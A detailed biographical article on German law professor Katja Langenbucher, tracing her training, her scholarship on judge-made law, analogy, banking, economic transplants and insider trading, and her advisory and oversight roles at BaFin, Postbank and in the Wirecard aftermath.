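# Katja Langenbucher: career in banking law, financial regulation and AI in finance

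## 1988 to 2007: legal training in Munich and the first chair in Marburg

Katja Langenbucher, born in Stuttgart in 1968, is a German law professor who works on company law, banking, financial market regulation and, in recent years, artificial intelligence in finance. According to the web page of her previous chair at Goethe University Frankfurt, the *Professur für Bürgerliches Recht, Wirtschaftsrecht und Bankrecht*, she moved to the university's Institute for Monetary and Financial Stability (IMFS) on 1 April 2026. She also directs the LawLab, a unit for legal questions about financial technology and AI at the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, and teaches regularly in Paris and New York.

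### The road to a German chair

German law professors have usually passed two state examinations and written two theses. The first examination completes the university course. Candidates then do a practical clerkship in courts and other legal offices before taking the second examination, which qualifies them to become judges or practise at the bar. Those who want a university career also earn a doctorate and then the Habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification based on a second major thesis. The Habilitation traditionally opens the way to a professorship, and the faculty uses it to certify which subjects the candidate may teach. Candidates then wait for a chair, often standing in for absent professors elsewhere. The pattern has lasted, as Philipps-Universität Marburg's *Curriculum Vitae* for a current public law professor shows. It lists a Habilitation at Cologne in 2022, a deputy professorship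 at Bochum and a Marburg chair from October 2024.

Most of the dates for Langenbucher's legal training and first chair come from two CVs, Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's *Lebenslauf Katja Christine Langenbucher* (in German) and Leibniz Institute SAFE's *Curriculum Vitae Katja Christine Langenbucher* (in English). She or her employers wrote both, and they are the only sources for her grades, her prizes and the Marburg dates.

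Langenbucher began studying law and philosophy at Konstanz in the summer of 1988 and moved to Munich that autumn. She completed a Bakkalaureat in philosophy in July 1990. She passed the first state examination in law in January 1993 with 13 points out of 18 and the second in May 1996 with 12. Both scores earned the grade "gut" (good), which only a small minority of candidates reach.

Between the two examinations, she was twice a visiting researcher at Harvard Law School. She worked as a research assistant to Arthur von Mehren, a comparative lawyer, throughout 1993 and to Joseph Weiler, a specialist in European Union law, from January to March 1996. She did not take a Harvard degree.

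Langenbucher received her doctorate from Munich, summa cum laude, in July 1995. Her supervisor was Claus-Wilhelm Canaris, a leading private lawyer who had himself written a book on how to establish that a statute has a gap. She also worked at his chair, but her CVs differ on her title and dates there. Leibniz Institute SAFE's CV lists her as "Assistant Professor", with the dates 1994–1996 in one list and 1994–2002 in another. Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's CV lists her as "Wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin" (a research associate on a professor's staff, not a junior professor in the American sense) from April 1994 to July 1996. The longer dates may still be partly right, since the Cambridge Law Journal listed her as a member of Munich's academic staff in November 1998.

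She spent 1996/97 at Cambridge, studying for a diploma in legal studies under Tony Weir of Trinity College. She completed her Habilitation in Munich on 8 February 2001, again with Canaris, and with Michael Coester. Although her thesis was in banking law, the subjects listed for the Habilitation were civil law, commercial and company law, European law, labour law and legal philosophy.

Langenbucher's dissertation won the law faculty's award in December 1995 and the university's in June 1996. That October, Bavaria gave her a grant prize for her second thesis, the Habilitation. The Bayerische Landesbank, a public-sector bank, awarded the finished thesis a prize in January 2002.

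### Judges who make law

Langenbucher published her doctoral thesis in 1996 as *Die Entwicklung und Auslegung von Richterrecht* ("Developing and interpreting judge-made law" in IMFS's *All Publications*). In it, she examined how judges develop German private law beyond the statutes and how lawyers should read the resulting rulings.

In a country with codified law, the traditional view is that parliament makes law and courts apply it, which leaves little room for either question. In *Höchstrichterliche Rechtsfindung und Auslegung gerichtlicher Entscheidungen*, Schönberger traces this view to revolutionary France, where Robespierre wanted to strike the word for case law from the language. Schönberger considers the view wrong because every judgment adds something to the law. Canaris, who supervised Langenbucher's work on this subject, and his co-author Karl Larenz held the more classical view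 that judicial development of the law continues the work of interpreting statutes.

The second question is harder than it sounds. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a famous common law case on product liability, a consumer found a snail in a bottle of ginger beer. One can read the ruling narrowly, as requiring Scottish makers of ginger beer in opaque bottles to keep snails out of them, or broadly, as requiring manufacturers to take care towards everyone who uses their products. Both readings fit the judgment, but only the broad one decides a later case about chemicals left in underwear.

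German scholarship still offers little on this. Strässer (2025), in *Die Interpretation von Präjudizien*, finds that textbooks explain at length how to interpret statutes but say little about where judge-made rules fit, although practitioners, especially in labour law, cannot state the law without them. In a footnote, Strässer quotes Langenbucher's 1996 remark that precedents are the daily bread of judges at every level. This suggests that specialists still use her book after nearly thirty years, but it is not evidence that courts adopted its method. A Latvian translation appeared in Riga in 2004 or 2005; her publication lists give different years.

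### Analogy in European law

Langenbucher's most accessible early work is *Argument by Analogy in European Law* (1998), a forty-one-page article in English in the Cambridge Law Journal. A. V. Demin of the Siberian Federal University has translated it into Russian as *Аргументация по аналогии в европейском праве*. In a note, Langenbucher thanks Tony Weir for comments.

The problem is that European judges come from two traditions and mean different things by "analogy". For a continental judge it is a way to fill a gap in a statute. A common-law judge uses it to carry the reason behind an earlier decision, its *ratio decidendi*, over to new facts. Underneath, Langenbucher finds one logical form, which she takes from the German theorists Koch and Rüßmann:

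1. O(x)
2. S(x, y)
3. (O(x) ∧ S(x, y)) → O(y)
4. Therefore O(y)

Here x is the situation that the statute or precedent already covers, O is the legal consequence attached to it, and y is the new case. Line 3 expresses equal treatment, meaning that like cases get like results. Line 2 is the difficult step, because any two things are alike in countless ways. Langenbucher answers that the rule's purpose determines which likeness counts. If a park bans cars to prevent noise and danger to walkers, it matters whether bicycles also endanger walkers, not whether they also have wheels.

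She illustrates the continental version with a used-car dealer. The German Civil Code of the time made a seller liable for damages if he deliberately concealed a defect, but it had no rule for a seller who falsely claimed a good quality, such as an automatic window defroster. The judge has to take three steps.

First, the law must have a gap. Langenbucher calls this the "negative-answer question", since a missing rule may mean that the legislator wanted no remedy. In the dealer's case, nothing suggests this. Second, the constitution must not forbid the analogy, as it does in criminal law. German courts refused to punish people who tapped electricity as thieves, because electricity was not clearly a "thing", and parliament had to pass a new offence in 1900. The dealer's case is not subject to this ban. Third, the cases must be alike in light of the rule's purpose. A seller who lies and a seller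 who conceals something both knowingly exploit a buyer's mistake to get a contract, so the seller who lies must also pay.

English judges face the same obstacles in another form. For them, the negative answer is an earlier decision that refused the claim. In *Hedley Byrne*, the House of Lords had to declare such a decision wrong before it could accept that careless financial advice can create liability without a contract. Later, in *White v Jones*, a solicitor failed to change a client's will in time, and the client's children lost their inheritance. The judges disagreed on whether this resembled *Hedley Byrne* because they framed the principle behind that case differently.

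Extending statutes by analogy has serious opponents, especially in England, where lawyers have tended to hold that the common law governs whatever a statute does not cover, and that a judge who stretches the statute usurps parliament's role. Two American judges and scholars, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, added that many statutes are bargains between interest groups, with no wider purpose to extend. Langenbucher replies that equal treatment requires the judge to decide a truly similar case as the legislator decided the first, and that European law has no common law to govern the cases a statute leaves out. She also argues that if a statute openly records a bargain, its purpose is too narrow for analogy, but if the legislators kept quiet about the bargain, judges may take the text at face value. This last reply is the weakest of the three because it lets a judge rely on a purpose that,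 on Posner's account, nobody had.

Langenbucher then distinguishes two techniques for European law. "Rule-based" analogy extends a detailed provision to a case it fails to cover, and requires all three steps. "Principle-based" analogy works case by case from a norm that requires the court to promote some value as far as possible, such as free trade between member states. It doesn't require a gap, because the norm itself already provides for expansion. Neither technique may be used where it would encroach on citizens' fundamental rights or the sovereignty of member states without a legal basis.

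Two cases about cargo lost at sea test the first technique. In 1978 the European Court of Justice heard the case of an exporter whose cargo had sunk on the way from Germany to Britain. The exporter could not prove that the goods had been imported, and the regulation on compensation for trade with new member states made no allowance for accidents at sea. The Court applied the allowance from a related regulation, because both regulations served to protect traders within the Community. Two years later it refused the same request over butter that sank in the North Sea. In its view, the compensation in that case existed to protect the common farm prices from currency swings, not to protect individual exporters. Advocate General Capotorti, who advised the Court, saw the purpose as free movement of farm goods and would have allowed the claim. Langenbucher concedes in a footnote that how one frames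 the purpose decides the analogy. Her method therefore forces judges to show their reasons but does not settle which framing is right.

Langenbucher is most critical on state liability. In *Francovich* (1991), Italy had failed to enact a directive that protected workers of insolvent employers. The workers could not rely on the directive directly and would otherwise have had no remedy, so the Court made the state liable. In *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), it extended this liability to a French brewery that German beer law had shut out, although the brewery could have invoked the Treaty in a German court to challenge the law itself. Langenbucher accepts that liability makes European law more effective in both cases. But she finds no proper argument that the extension respects the sovereignty of the member states, which weighs more heavily when another remedy exists.

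Work on the subject has continued with broader aims. Linden-Retek's *History, System, Principle, Analogy* treats analogy as one of four paradigms of legitimacy in European law, rather than only as a way to fill gaps in farm regulations.

### Who pays for a forged transfer?

Langenbucher turned from method to banking in her Habilitation thesis. *Die Risikozuordnung im bargeldlosen Zahlungsverkehr* (2001) is about who bears the loss when a cashless payment goes wrong.

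As Pfeiffer explains in *Zivilrechtliche Probleme des Phone Banking*, a current account in the law of the late 1990s was a contract under which the bank managed the customer's affairs for a fee, and each transfer needed a separate instruction from the customer. The bank could charge the account because it had carried out such an instruction. If a thief forged a customer's signature on a transfer form for 5,000 marks, emptied the receiving account the same day and disappeared, the bank had to put the money back because the customer had given no instruction. The bank then had only a claim against the thief.

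The outcome may differ if the customer knew that someone had stolen the forms and did not tell the bank. The bank can then argue that the customer broke a duty under the account contract and owes damages, which may shift some or all of the loss back to the customer. This is the general law of the period, not Langenbucher's own solution, but it shows why the question was complex enough for a book. Cards, direct debits and telephone orders each change who could have prevented the fraud and who can prove what happened.

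Legislators have since codified much of the answer. Pavalenco (2010), in *Zahlungskarte*, traces the German rule on payment cards from the old § 676h of the Civil Code through a 2007 EU directive to § 675u, which bars a bank from claiming reimbursement for a payment the customer did not authorise. Some points are still disputed. Shi (2024), in *Unautorisierte Zahlungen im bargeldlosen Zahlungsverkehr*, examines which methods of attack count as unauthorised payments under the later EU directive, who must prove authorisation, and how bank and customer share the risk of misuse.

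### Marburg, 2002 to 2007

After her Habilitation, Langenbucher stood in for professors at Munich and Heidelberg. In the summer of 2002 she held a Heisenberg grant, which the German Research Foundation gives to scholars who are ready for a chair. The same year she became professor of civil law and of German and European commercial, company and banking law at Marburg. The post was a C4 chair, the highest pay grade for professors at the time, and she also directed the university's institute for commercial and business law.

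At Marburg, Langenbucher continued to publish on the subjects of both her theses. Goethe-Universität Frankfurt's *Publikationen* lists articles on the misuse of credit cards in distance selling (2002) and on partner cards (2004), and a handbook on payments that she edited with two colleagues in 2004. On judge-made law, she wrote about prospective overruling, where a court announces a new rule but applies it only to later cases, first for Germany in 2003 and then for England in 2006. She also wrote increasingly on company law, which neither thesis was about, covering hidden contributions in kind to private companies in 2003, capital-market liability in 2005 and the independence of supervisory board members in 2007.

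## 2007 to 2026: the Frankfurt chair, SAFE and teaching abroad

Langenbucher left Marburg in 2007 for a full professorship at Goethe University Frankfurt. Her chair covers civil law (the general law of contracts, property and damages), business law and banking law. In business and banking law, she has worked mostly on companies, the markets where they raise money, and banks. The chair therefore combined the subject of her second thesis with the company law she had taken up at Marburg.

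### A private lawyer among economists

The chair was part of the House of Finance, the university centre that brings together researchers in finance, economics and financial law. German private lawyers are trained to interpret statutes and judgments rather than to build models and test them on data, as economists do. In the Leibniz Institute SAFE's 2018 interview *Beware of Falling Prey to the Promise of Reducing Complexity*, Langenbucher said that work on financial markets draws a lawyer towards the United States, where economic insight is a natural part of lawmaking. She wanted to understand how this works there in practice and why it is not common in Europe.

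In Frankfurt, Langenbucher worked with economists and finance scholars. According to IMFS's publication list, she wrote with the economist Guido Friebel in 2011 on whether pay rules can hold bankers accountable for failures. With Andreas Hackethal, a finance professor, and Steffen Meyer, she wrote on protecting bank customers by showing them how their investments had performed. A later article with the economist Loriana Pelizzon dealt with short selling (betting that a share price will fall).

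She also edited two books with economists. *Financial Regulation: A Transatlantic Perspective* (2015), with Ester Faia, Hackethal and Michael Haliassos, compares American and European approaches. *Capital Markets Union and Beyond* (2019), with Franklin Allen, Faia and Haliassos, is about the EU's plan to merge its members' capital markets.

SAFE, short for "Sustainable Architecture for Finance in Europe", began as a research centre at the House of Finance with funding from the state of Hesse. In 2020 it joined the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes that the federal government and the states fund together. Langenbucher was one of SAFE's principal investigators (project leaders) from 2012 to 2021. She then became a "bridge professor", with a post at the institute alongside her university chair. Her latest CV, from 2026, gives October 2021 as the start date, while Leibniz Institute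 SAFE's *Prof. Dr. Katja Langenbucher* gives November, the month the LawLab began. She also sat on the House of Finance's board from 2019 to 2024.

Langenbucher joined the IMFS in April 2026, succeeding Roland Broemel. According to IMFS (2026), Broemel wanted to concentrate on topics outside the institute's fields and took up a chair of public law in the same faculty. Her new title adds monetary law and digital assets to private law and financial regulation. Her colleagues at the institute include Haliassos, her co-editor on both books.

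### What lawyers borrow from economists

Langenbucher's main book from these years is *Economic Transplants*, which Cambridge University Press published in October 2017. She had worked towards it for several years, publishing an article on "economic and legal transplants" in insider trading in 2013 and the chapter *Household finance and the law* in 2015. In 2015/16 she held a Volkswagen Foundation "opus magnum" grant, which gives professors time to write a major book.

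In the book, Langenbucher asks why lawyers import economic theories and how the theories change in the process. Comparative lawyers call a rule that one country adopts from another a "legal transplant", while an "economic transplant" moves between disciplines. Langenbucher credits the term to Lianos, whose 2009 study of competition law, *‘Lost in Translation’?*, used it for specific economic concepts, such as market power, that lawyers have "translated" into legal discourse. She uses it more widely, for theories, empirical studies and even simplified claims that become part of a legal argument or a law.

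She explains these borrowings by distinguishing an internal from an external point of view on law. Someone with an internal point of view takes part in the legal system, like a judge who starts from the text and asks how it fits with other rules and principles. Someone with an external point of view observes the system as a scientist might, and asks how people react to a rule or whether it meets some measurable goal. Economic transplants occur where the two overlap, because a finding made from outside becomes a reason within the law.

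Executive pay shows how this happens. According to agency theory, managers do not automatically act in the shareholders' interest, and shareholders with small stakes find it too costly to monitor them. The proposed remedy is to pay managers partly in stock options, so that both groups profit when the share price rises. Many legislators followed this reasoning and made such plans easier to adopt. *Professor Katja Langenbucher* (Scientia, 2018) summarizes her argument that pay then became a technical problem about incentives, and questions of fairness and inequality dropped out of the debate.

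Langenbucher thinks economics attracts lawmakers because it seems to offer three things:

- **Measurement.** Economists appear to supply tested predictions of what a rule will do. The EU's impact assessments, which try to estimate the effects of legislation, rest on this hope.
- **Simplicity.** A tangled political or legal question becomes one clear question with a known method for answering it.
- **A common language.** Lawmakers from more than two dozen legal systems can discuss incentives more easily than each other's legal concepts. Economic arguments also sound scientific, which helps EU institutions when critics question their democratic credentials.

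She finds a danger in each. Politicians tend to repeat an economic result without its assumptions, which turns it into what she calls an "economic cliché". A rule that looks good in isolation may upset other parts of the law, because courts use the same terms in several places. Parliaments are more willing to leave a question to specialists if it seems technical.

Her example of this last danger is the Lamfalussy process, the EU's method for making financial market rules quickly. Parliament takes part in making the framework laws, but the European Commission fills in many of the details, and the supervisory agencies issue guidelines. Outsiders find it hard to join a debate conducted in expert language, while the regulated firms have the expertise and a reason to lobby.

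### When does news become inside information?

The "reasonable investor" is her main example from the courts. EU law bans trading on inside information and requires companies to publish it at once, unless they have grounds for delay. These rules cover information that is not public, is precise enough, and would probably have a significant effect on the price. Information meets the last condition if a reasonable investor would be likely to use it in deciding whether to buy or sell.

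The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *Geltl v Daimler* (2012), which Langenbucher describes in detail in *Insider Trading in European Law* (2024). DaimlerChrysler's share price rose after its chief executive resigned in July 2005. He had discussed resigning with board members, employees and others in the months before the supervisory board accepted his resignation. Markus Geltl, who had sold his shares during those months, sued for damages, arguing that the company should have told the market earlier. The company replied that nothing was certain until the board had voted.

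The Court held that a step on the way to an event can itself be inside information. For a future event, there must be a "realistic prospect" that it will happen. The Court refused to lower that threshold for events that would move the price a great deal. The US Supreme Court's test is different, since it weighs probability and magnitude together:

expected price effect = probability of the event × price change if it happens

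Suppose an insider knows that a company has a 5% chance of receiving a takeover bid that would raise its €100 share price by 60%. The expected effect is 0.05 × €60, or €3 a share, so a rational investor would want to know about the possible bid. But if a European court thinks 5% is not a realistic prospect, the information is not precise and the insider is allowed to trade on it.

The Court also said that reasonable investors use all the information available in advance. This resembles the perfectly informed investor of an economic model, but the Court did not apply the model's calculations when deciding whether information was precise. In the book, Langenbucher concludes that the Court mixed legal and economic ideas and reached a result that economic theory would not necessarily support.

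Economic theory fits *Lafonta* (2015) better. The French company Wendel had contracts with four banks, and the value of these contracts followed the share price of Saint-Gobain, another French company. The banks bought Saint-Gobain shares to hedge their risk. Wendel later ended the contracts and acquired 17.6% of Saint-Gobain. The French market authority found that Wendel had planned this from the start and should have told the market. According to RPC's *Meaning of information of a precise nature in market abuse clarified*, the authority imposed a €1.5 million penalty on Wendel and its chief executive, Jean-Bernard Lafonta.

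Lafonta argued that the information was not precise because nobody could have known whether it would push the price up or down. Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2015) reported that the Court rejected this because a reasonable investor can use information without knowing which way the price will move. For example, an investor who expects a large move can buy options both to buy and to sell the share at today's price, and profit if the price moves in either direction by more than the total cost of the options.

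Neither case settles how rational the reasonable investor is. An article on Verfassungsblog contrasts American courts, which largely treat this investor as the embodiment of rational markets, with Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which expects a reasonable investor to allow for other people's irrational reactions. Langenbucher considers the choice normative, so trading data cannot settle it. More information counts as inside information if the reasonable investor also tries to predict how others will react than if the investor cares only about a company's long-term value.

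The choice is harder because the EU uses the same definition for insider trading and for company disclosure. A broad definition catches more unfair trading, but it also forces companies to publish a lot of trivial news. Langenbucher leans towards the narrow definition, though she admits that it leaves a loophole for insiders. In 2021 the European Commission suggested a definition based on a "rational investor" and long-term value, which would have put the economist's idea of an investor into the statute, but it never became law.

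### No checklist for judges

In her 2015 chapter, Langenbucher proposed a "filter" for lawyers to apply to economic arguments. By the end of the book she had largely given up the idea. To use such a checklist well, a lawyer would need to know the current state of economics, spot its errors, and follow how a finding changes as it passes through politics, legislation and the courts.

She is also doubtful about training judges in economics, because she sees no way to keep large parts of the profession up to date. Her position on expert witnesses hardened. In the book's introduction, she leaves open whether a term like "reasonable investor" might allow a judge to defer to an economist, as a judge in a malpractice case may defer to a doctor. In the 2018 interview, she rules this out, because experts answer questions of fact and the reasonable investor is a question of law.

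She instead recommends transparency, mainly from regulators and lawmakers, who should separate what a study robustly supports from the policy someone is trying to promote with it. This advice is sensible but modest, and it partly faces the problem that ruled out the checklist, since ministry officials also need to know enough economics to recognise a weak assumption. The book also does not establish how often economic transplants do harm. Langenbucher counted no laws or judgments and calls her examples anecdotal evidence that the phenomenon exists.

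### The symposium

In August 2022, the journal *Accounting, Economics, and Law* published a symposium on the book, titled *Economic Transplants on Law-making*. It contains three pieces, one by Langenbucher and two by commentators, which had appeared online in 2020. One of the commentaries is *On the Danger of "Economic Transplants"* by Matthias Thiemann, a scholar at Sciences Po in Paris.

In *Do Lawyers Need Economists?*, the other commentator, Avi-Yonah (2020), calls the book outstanding and takes its doubts further. Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer at Michigan and one of the journal's editors, welcomes empirical research but questions whether economic theory helps tax lawyers at all.

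The evidence comes from American taxation of foreign companies. In the 1930s, rich Americans moved income into companies they controlled in tax havens. Congress taxed the owners on that income simply because it was unfair for them to escape tax. In the 1960s, the Kennedy administration wanted a similar rule for foreign subsidiaries of American corporations. Stanley Surrey, the Treasury official in charge, chose to argue for it on the basis of "capital export neutrality" rather than fairness, because the theory seemed more scientific. It holds that tax should not give firms a reason to invest abroad rather than at home.

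In the 1990s, multinationals that wanted lower taxes found economists with a rival theory that taxing these profits was inefficient unless other countries did too. Avi-Yonah thinks this gave Congress cover to abolish the tax in 2017, and he ultimately blames Surrey for basing the debate on economics. This case supports Langenbucher's warning about scientific-sounding arguments, but it is only one example. Multinationals had billions at stake and would probably have fought a tax justified by fairness too.

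Langenbucher's own contribution, *Synthesis of "Economic Transplants"* (2021), restates the book's argument in fifteen pages. She offers a hypothesis about why economics tempts company and financial lawyers, and explains why the two disciplines' methods often do not match.

### Books for students and practitioners

Most German lawyers are more likely to come across her work in reference books. The textbook *Aktien- und Kapitalmarktrecht* (fifth edition, 2022) covers both the law of stock corporations and the law of the markets where their shares are traded. She also edits a textbook on European private and business law and co-wrote its chapter on legal method, the subject of her first thesis.

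Langenbucher and her colleagues have edited the *Bankrechts-Kommentar*, a banking law commentary for practitioners, since 2013. A German legal commentary goes through statutes section by section and collects the case law and disputes on each, so a judge or bank lawyer can look up a single rule. Langenbucher covers payment services, including § 675u on unauthorised payments, and wrote an introduction to virtual currencies. C.H. Beck plans to publish a fourth edition in February 2027.

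### Paris, New York and shorter stays

The details of her posts abroad come from her CV and from profiles that she or her employers supplied. Her longest connection is with Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris, where she held the Alfred Grosser chair in the winter of 2008/09. She was a permanent guest professor there from 2009 to 2012 and has been an affiliated professor at its law school since then. She spent the autumn of 2018 at Fordham Law School in New York as Edward Mulligan Distinguished Visiting Professor and has been a regular visiting professor there since 2019. She has also lectured since 2018 for a Harvard Law School programme on international financial systems.

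She visited other universities once each. She was a senior visiting fellow at the London School of Economics in 2012/13 and a visiting professor at the Sorbonne in autumn 2013. In 2015/16 she taught at the University of Vienna and the city's Wirtschaftsuniversität, and then at Columbia Law School in February and March 2016. She was Bok Visiting International Professor at Penn Law School in March and April 2022.

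Her writing on insider trading also spans Europe and America. She wrote the 2024 overview partly for American readers, with regular comparisons to US law. In *Insider Trading in Crypto Assets* (2026), an essay in Fordham's journal of corporate and financial law, she asks whether the reasons for banning insider trading in shares also apply to crypto assets.

The University of Zurich has named Langenbucher Verena Meyer Visiting Professor for 2026/27. In December 2023, New York University's law school invited her to join its Global Faculty, a group of visiting professors from abroad. IMFS's profile and Goethe University's *Prof. Dr. Katja Langenbucher* both give 2026 as the start of the New York post, but her newest CV lists the teaching for autumn 2027, during a stay planned for 2027/28.

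## 2004 to 2026: advising governments and overseeing banks and regulators

Langenbucher's public work outside the university began in April 2004, when she joined the scientific advisory board of Germany's development ministry for six years. She has since helped oversee a bank and a financial regulator, and has advised ministries and parliaments. The oversight roles carry more power than the advisory ones, since a supervisory board can dismiss a bank's managers but a ministry can ignore its advisers. Most of the dates come from her CVs on the websites of Leibniz Institute SAFE and Goethe-Universität Frankfurt.

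### Postbank's supervisory board

From 2014 to 2018, Langenbucher sat on the supervisory board of Deutsche Postbank, a retail bank in Bonn. In German stock corporations, an executive board runs the business, and a separate supervisory board appoints its members, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. The position gave her more direct power over a company than any of her other roles, though she shared it with the rest of the board. The *Biographical note* from MOCOMILA, the international committee of monetary lawyers that she joined in 2024, gives the same years, but she may have supplied them herself.

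Langenbucher had written about supervisory boards before she served on one. SAFE's *Publications Katja Langenbucher* lists a 2012 article on supervisory boards in financial institutions and a 2013 handbook chapter on their members' rights, duties and liability. She wrote about the subject again in 2020, after her term had ended.

Since 2017 she has also sat on the board of the Fondation nationale des sciences politiques, the foundation behind Sciences Po.

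### Two roles at BaFin

From 2017 to 2021, Langenbucher belonged to the appeals committee of BaFin, which supervises Germany's banks, insurers and securities markets. She probably dealt with objections to BaFin's orders in company takeovers. In German administrative law, people often have to file an objection with the authority that issued an order before they can challenge it in court. Her German CV calls the committee the "Widerspruchsausschuss" (objections committee), and the contents list in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Wertpapiererwerbs- und Übernahmegesetz (WpÜG)*, an edition of the German takeover act, includes a committee of that name under BaFin's powers.

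In May 2019, according to her German CV, she also joined BaFin's Administrative Council. BaFin's *Function and composition of the Administrative Council* (2023) confirms the seat but not the start date, and lists her as one of three representatives of academia as of December 2022. The council then had 17 voting members: six from federal ministries, five from the Bundestag, the German parliament, and six experts, three of them recommended by the banking, insurance and fund industries. IMFS still described her as a member in April 2026. Terms last four years, so the Finance Ministry, which appoints the members, must have reappointed her at least once.

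The council approves BaFin's budget and annual accounts. According to BaFin's *Jahresbericht 2020*, the council approved a budget of €436.5 million for 2020, 14.3% more than the year before, mainly to pay for staff and IT. The companies BaFin supervises fund this budget, which is one reason their industries have a say in the council's membership.

Langenbucher's English CV calls the council a "supervisory board", but it has much less power than Postbank's supervisory board. *Der Verwaltungsrat der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht*, an August 2020 paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), sets out the differences. The council controls how BaFin manages its money, not how it supervises banks or markets. It cannot appoint or dismiss the president or propose a candidate, and it has no right to see BaFin's files. The Finance Ministry is responsible for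 checking the legality and substance of BaFin's work.

BaFin's statute (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Satzung der Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht*, 2002) does, however, require the president and the executive directors to keep the council informed. Any member may demand a report from the president, but needs the support of two others if the president refuses. The seats are unpaid. Members must tell the ministry if they sit on the board of a commercial company, and they may not vote on decisions that directly affect that company's interests.

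### Advice to ministries and parliaments

Since May 2018, Langenbucher has advised the Finance Ministry as a member of its working group on financial market legislation. The ministry also appoints her to BaFin's council. In October 2019, she joined an expert group on company law at the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that works on proposals for European law.

Some of her advice is public because it took the form of commissioned studies:

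- **Investment advice (2011).** For the German consumer protection ministry, she worked with Hackethal, the economist Roman Inderst and others on how financial advice could serve customers better.
- **Women on boards (2013).** She wrote a note for the European Parliament on the legal aspects of gender balance on German company boards.
- **EU financial law (2017).** With Tobias Tröger, a Frankfurt colleague, and two others, she gave the Parliament's economic committee a systematic overview of economic and financial legislation.

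Her CV also lists projects with BaFin in 2007, a Russian agency for restructuring mortgages in 2009, the German family ministry in 2011 and the Bundestag in 2023. Together with Harvard's programme on international financial systems, she worked with financial supervisors from Ukraine in 2023 and Israel in 2024.

It is hard to trace any particular law to this work. Germany, for example, introduced a quota for women on the supervisory boards of large listed companies in 2015, and the EU adopted a directive on the subject in 2022. Langenbucher's 2013 note was one contribution to a long political fight, and the later laws are not evidence that it changed anyone's vote.

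### The forum on the Capital Markets Union

European companies borrow mostly from banks, while American companies raise more of their money by selling shares and bonds to investors. The Capital Markets Union, which the European Commission launched in 2015, is meant to make such investment easier across borders within the EU. A Dutch pension fund that wants to buy shares in a small Portuguese company may struggle to find accounts it can compare with those of other companies. It may also have to reclaim tax from the Portuguese authorities, and it needs to know what happens under Portuguese law if the company fails. Each obstacle is small, but together they lead investors to keep their money in their own countries.

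The Commission set up a High-Level Forum of practitioners and scholars in 2019 to suggest what to do next, and Langenbucher was a member until it finished in 2020. Its final report, published in June 2020, made 17 recommendations, including a single access point where investors could find information on companies throughout the EU, simpler rules for smaller companies that want to list on a stock exchange, and easier refunds of tax on cross-border investments. The forum also recommended more similar insolvency laws and closer coordination of national supervisors.

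The Commission took up the forum's proposal for a single access point in its action plan that September, and the EU passed legislation for it in 2023. But the report was a collective work, so this success belongs to the whole forum and doesn't show what Langenbucher contributed.

She wrote about the report that same year in *Building a Capital Market*, an article for the *European Company and Financial Law Review*. She had been a member of the forum, so the article is not an independent assessment. She also connected the Capital Markets Union with shareholders' rights in a 2020 book chapter with Johannes Adolff. In 2024 she and five co-authors published a paper on the geopolitical case for the union, and in February 2026 she lectured in Vienna on centralising financial supervision.

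### The collapse of Wirecard

The forum finished its report in June 2020, the same month that €1.9 billion in cash turned out to be missing from the accounts of Wirecard, a payments company near Munich. Wirecard was a member of the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, and it soon filed for insolvency. LSE (2020) puts the loss in market value at €13 billion within a week and calls the case the largest accounting fraud in German post-war history.

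The auditor, EY, said outsiders had deceived it with false documents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Fall of Wirecard* (2020) notes that EY reported the problem only after KPMG, another auditing firm, had said it could not verify the cash. EY's explanation covered the 2019 audit but not the earlier ones.

BaFin also drew heavy criticism. It supervised Wirecard's bank but not the parent company. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, a private body, was initially responsible for examining the parent's accounts, and it appeared to blame its failure on a lack of resources. Journalists asked why BaFin had not questioned the panel's work more closely or taken over the examination. BaFin reported that its press officers answered about 1,500 enquiries on Wirecard in 2020.

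Critics also complained that BaFin had acted against people who bet on Wirecard's fall. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they have a good reason to look for fraud. In February 2019, after press reports of accounting irregularities at Wirecard, BaFin banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard shares for two months. According to BaFin's *Jahresbericht 2019*, it had never before imposed such a ban on a single share.

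In June 2020, BaFin began to investigate whether any of its employees had used inside information in private trades linked to Wirecard. That October, it barred all staff with possible access to inside information, 87% of its workforce, from trading the shares and bonds of financial companies in the EU.

### Why nobody stopped it

In 2020, Langenbucher published a comment in a German business law journal under a title that translates as "Wirecard – a timely scandal". In a longer version on SAFE's blog, she also wrote that she expected the institutions she discussed to need investment in big data and artificial intelligence. She and Jan Pieter Krahnen, a finance professor in Frankfurt, proposed reforming securities supervision in Europe.

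Langenbucher, Leuz and colleagues gave the fullest account that November in *What are the wider supervisory implications of the Wirecard case?* (2020), a study for the European Parliament's economic committee. They conclude that all the lines of defence against fraud contributed to the scandal: the company's internal controls, the external audits, the bodies that oversee financial reporting and auditors, and the market supervisor. They also make eight suggestions for reforming market oversight in Germany and Europe.

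Several checks offer less protection when each relies on the one before. A bank may lend because an auditor has approved a company's accounts, and investors may then take the loan as a sign that the company is sound. If the auditor missed fraud, the bank and the investors repeat the mistake.

In a statement published by the European Parliament, Langenbucher stressed that private bodies had done no better than the supervisors. Neither large institutional shareholders nor activist investors raised the alarm, and almost all outside lenders missed the problem too, including banks with open credit lines to Wirecard. This is awkward for much company law scholarship, which expects people with money at stake in a company to monitor its managers.

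She also discussed BaFin's close ties to the Finance Ministry. A ministry may hesitate to let its agency challenge a company that politicians admire. But Langenbucher pointed out that the German constitution makes it hard to separate the two. Under the prevailing interpretation, the principle of democracy requires a public agency's powers to derive from the government, so independent agencies are rare. If nobody in government answers for an agency, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for its mistakes. In 2021 she, Krahnen, the public lawyer Ann-Katrin Kaufhold and Patrick Blank published a reform proposal, *BaFin (in)dependence*.

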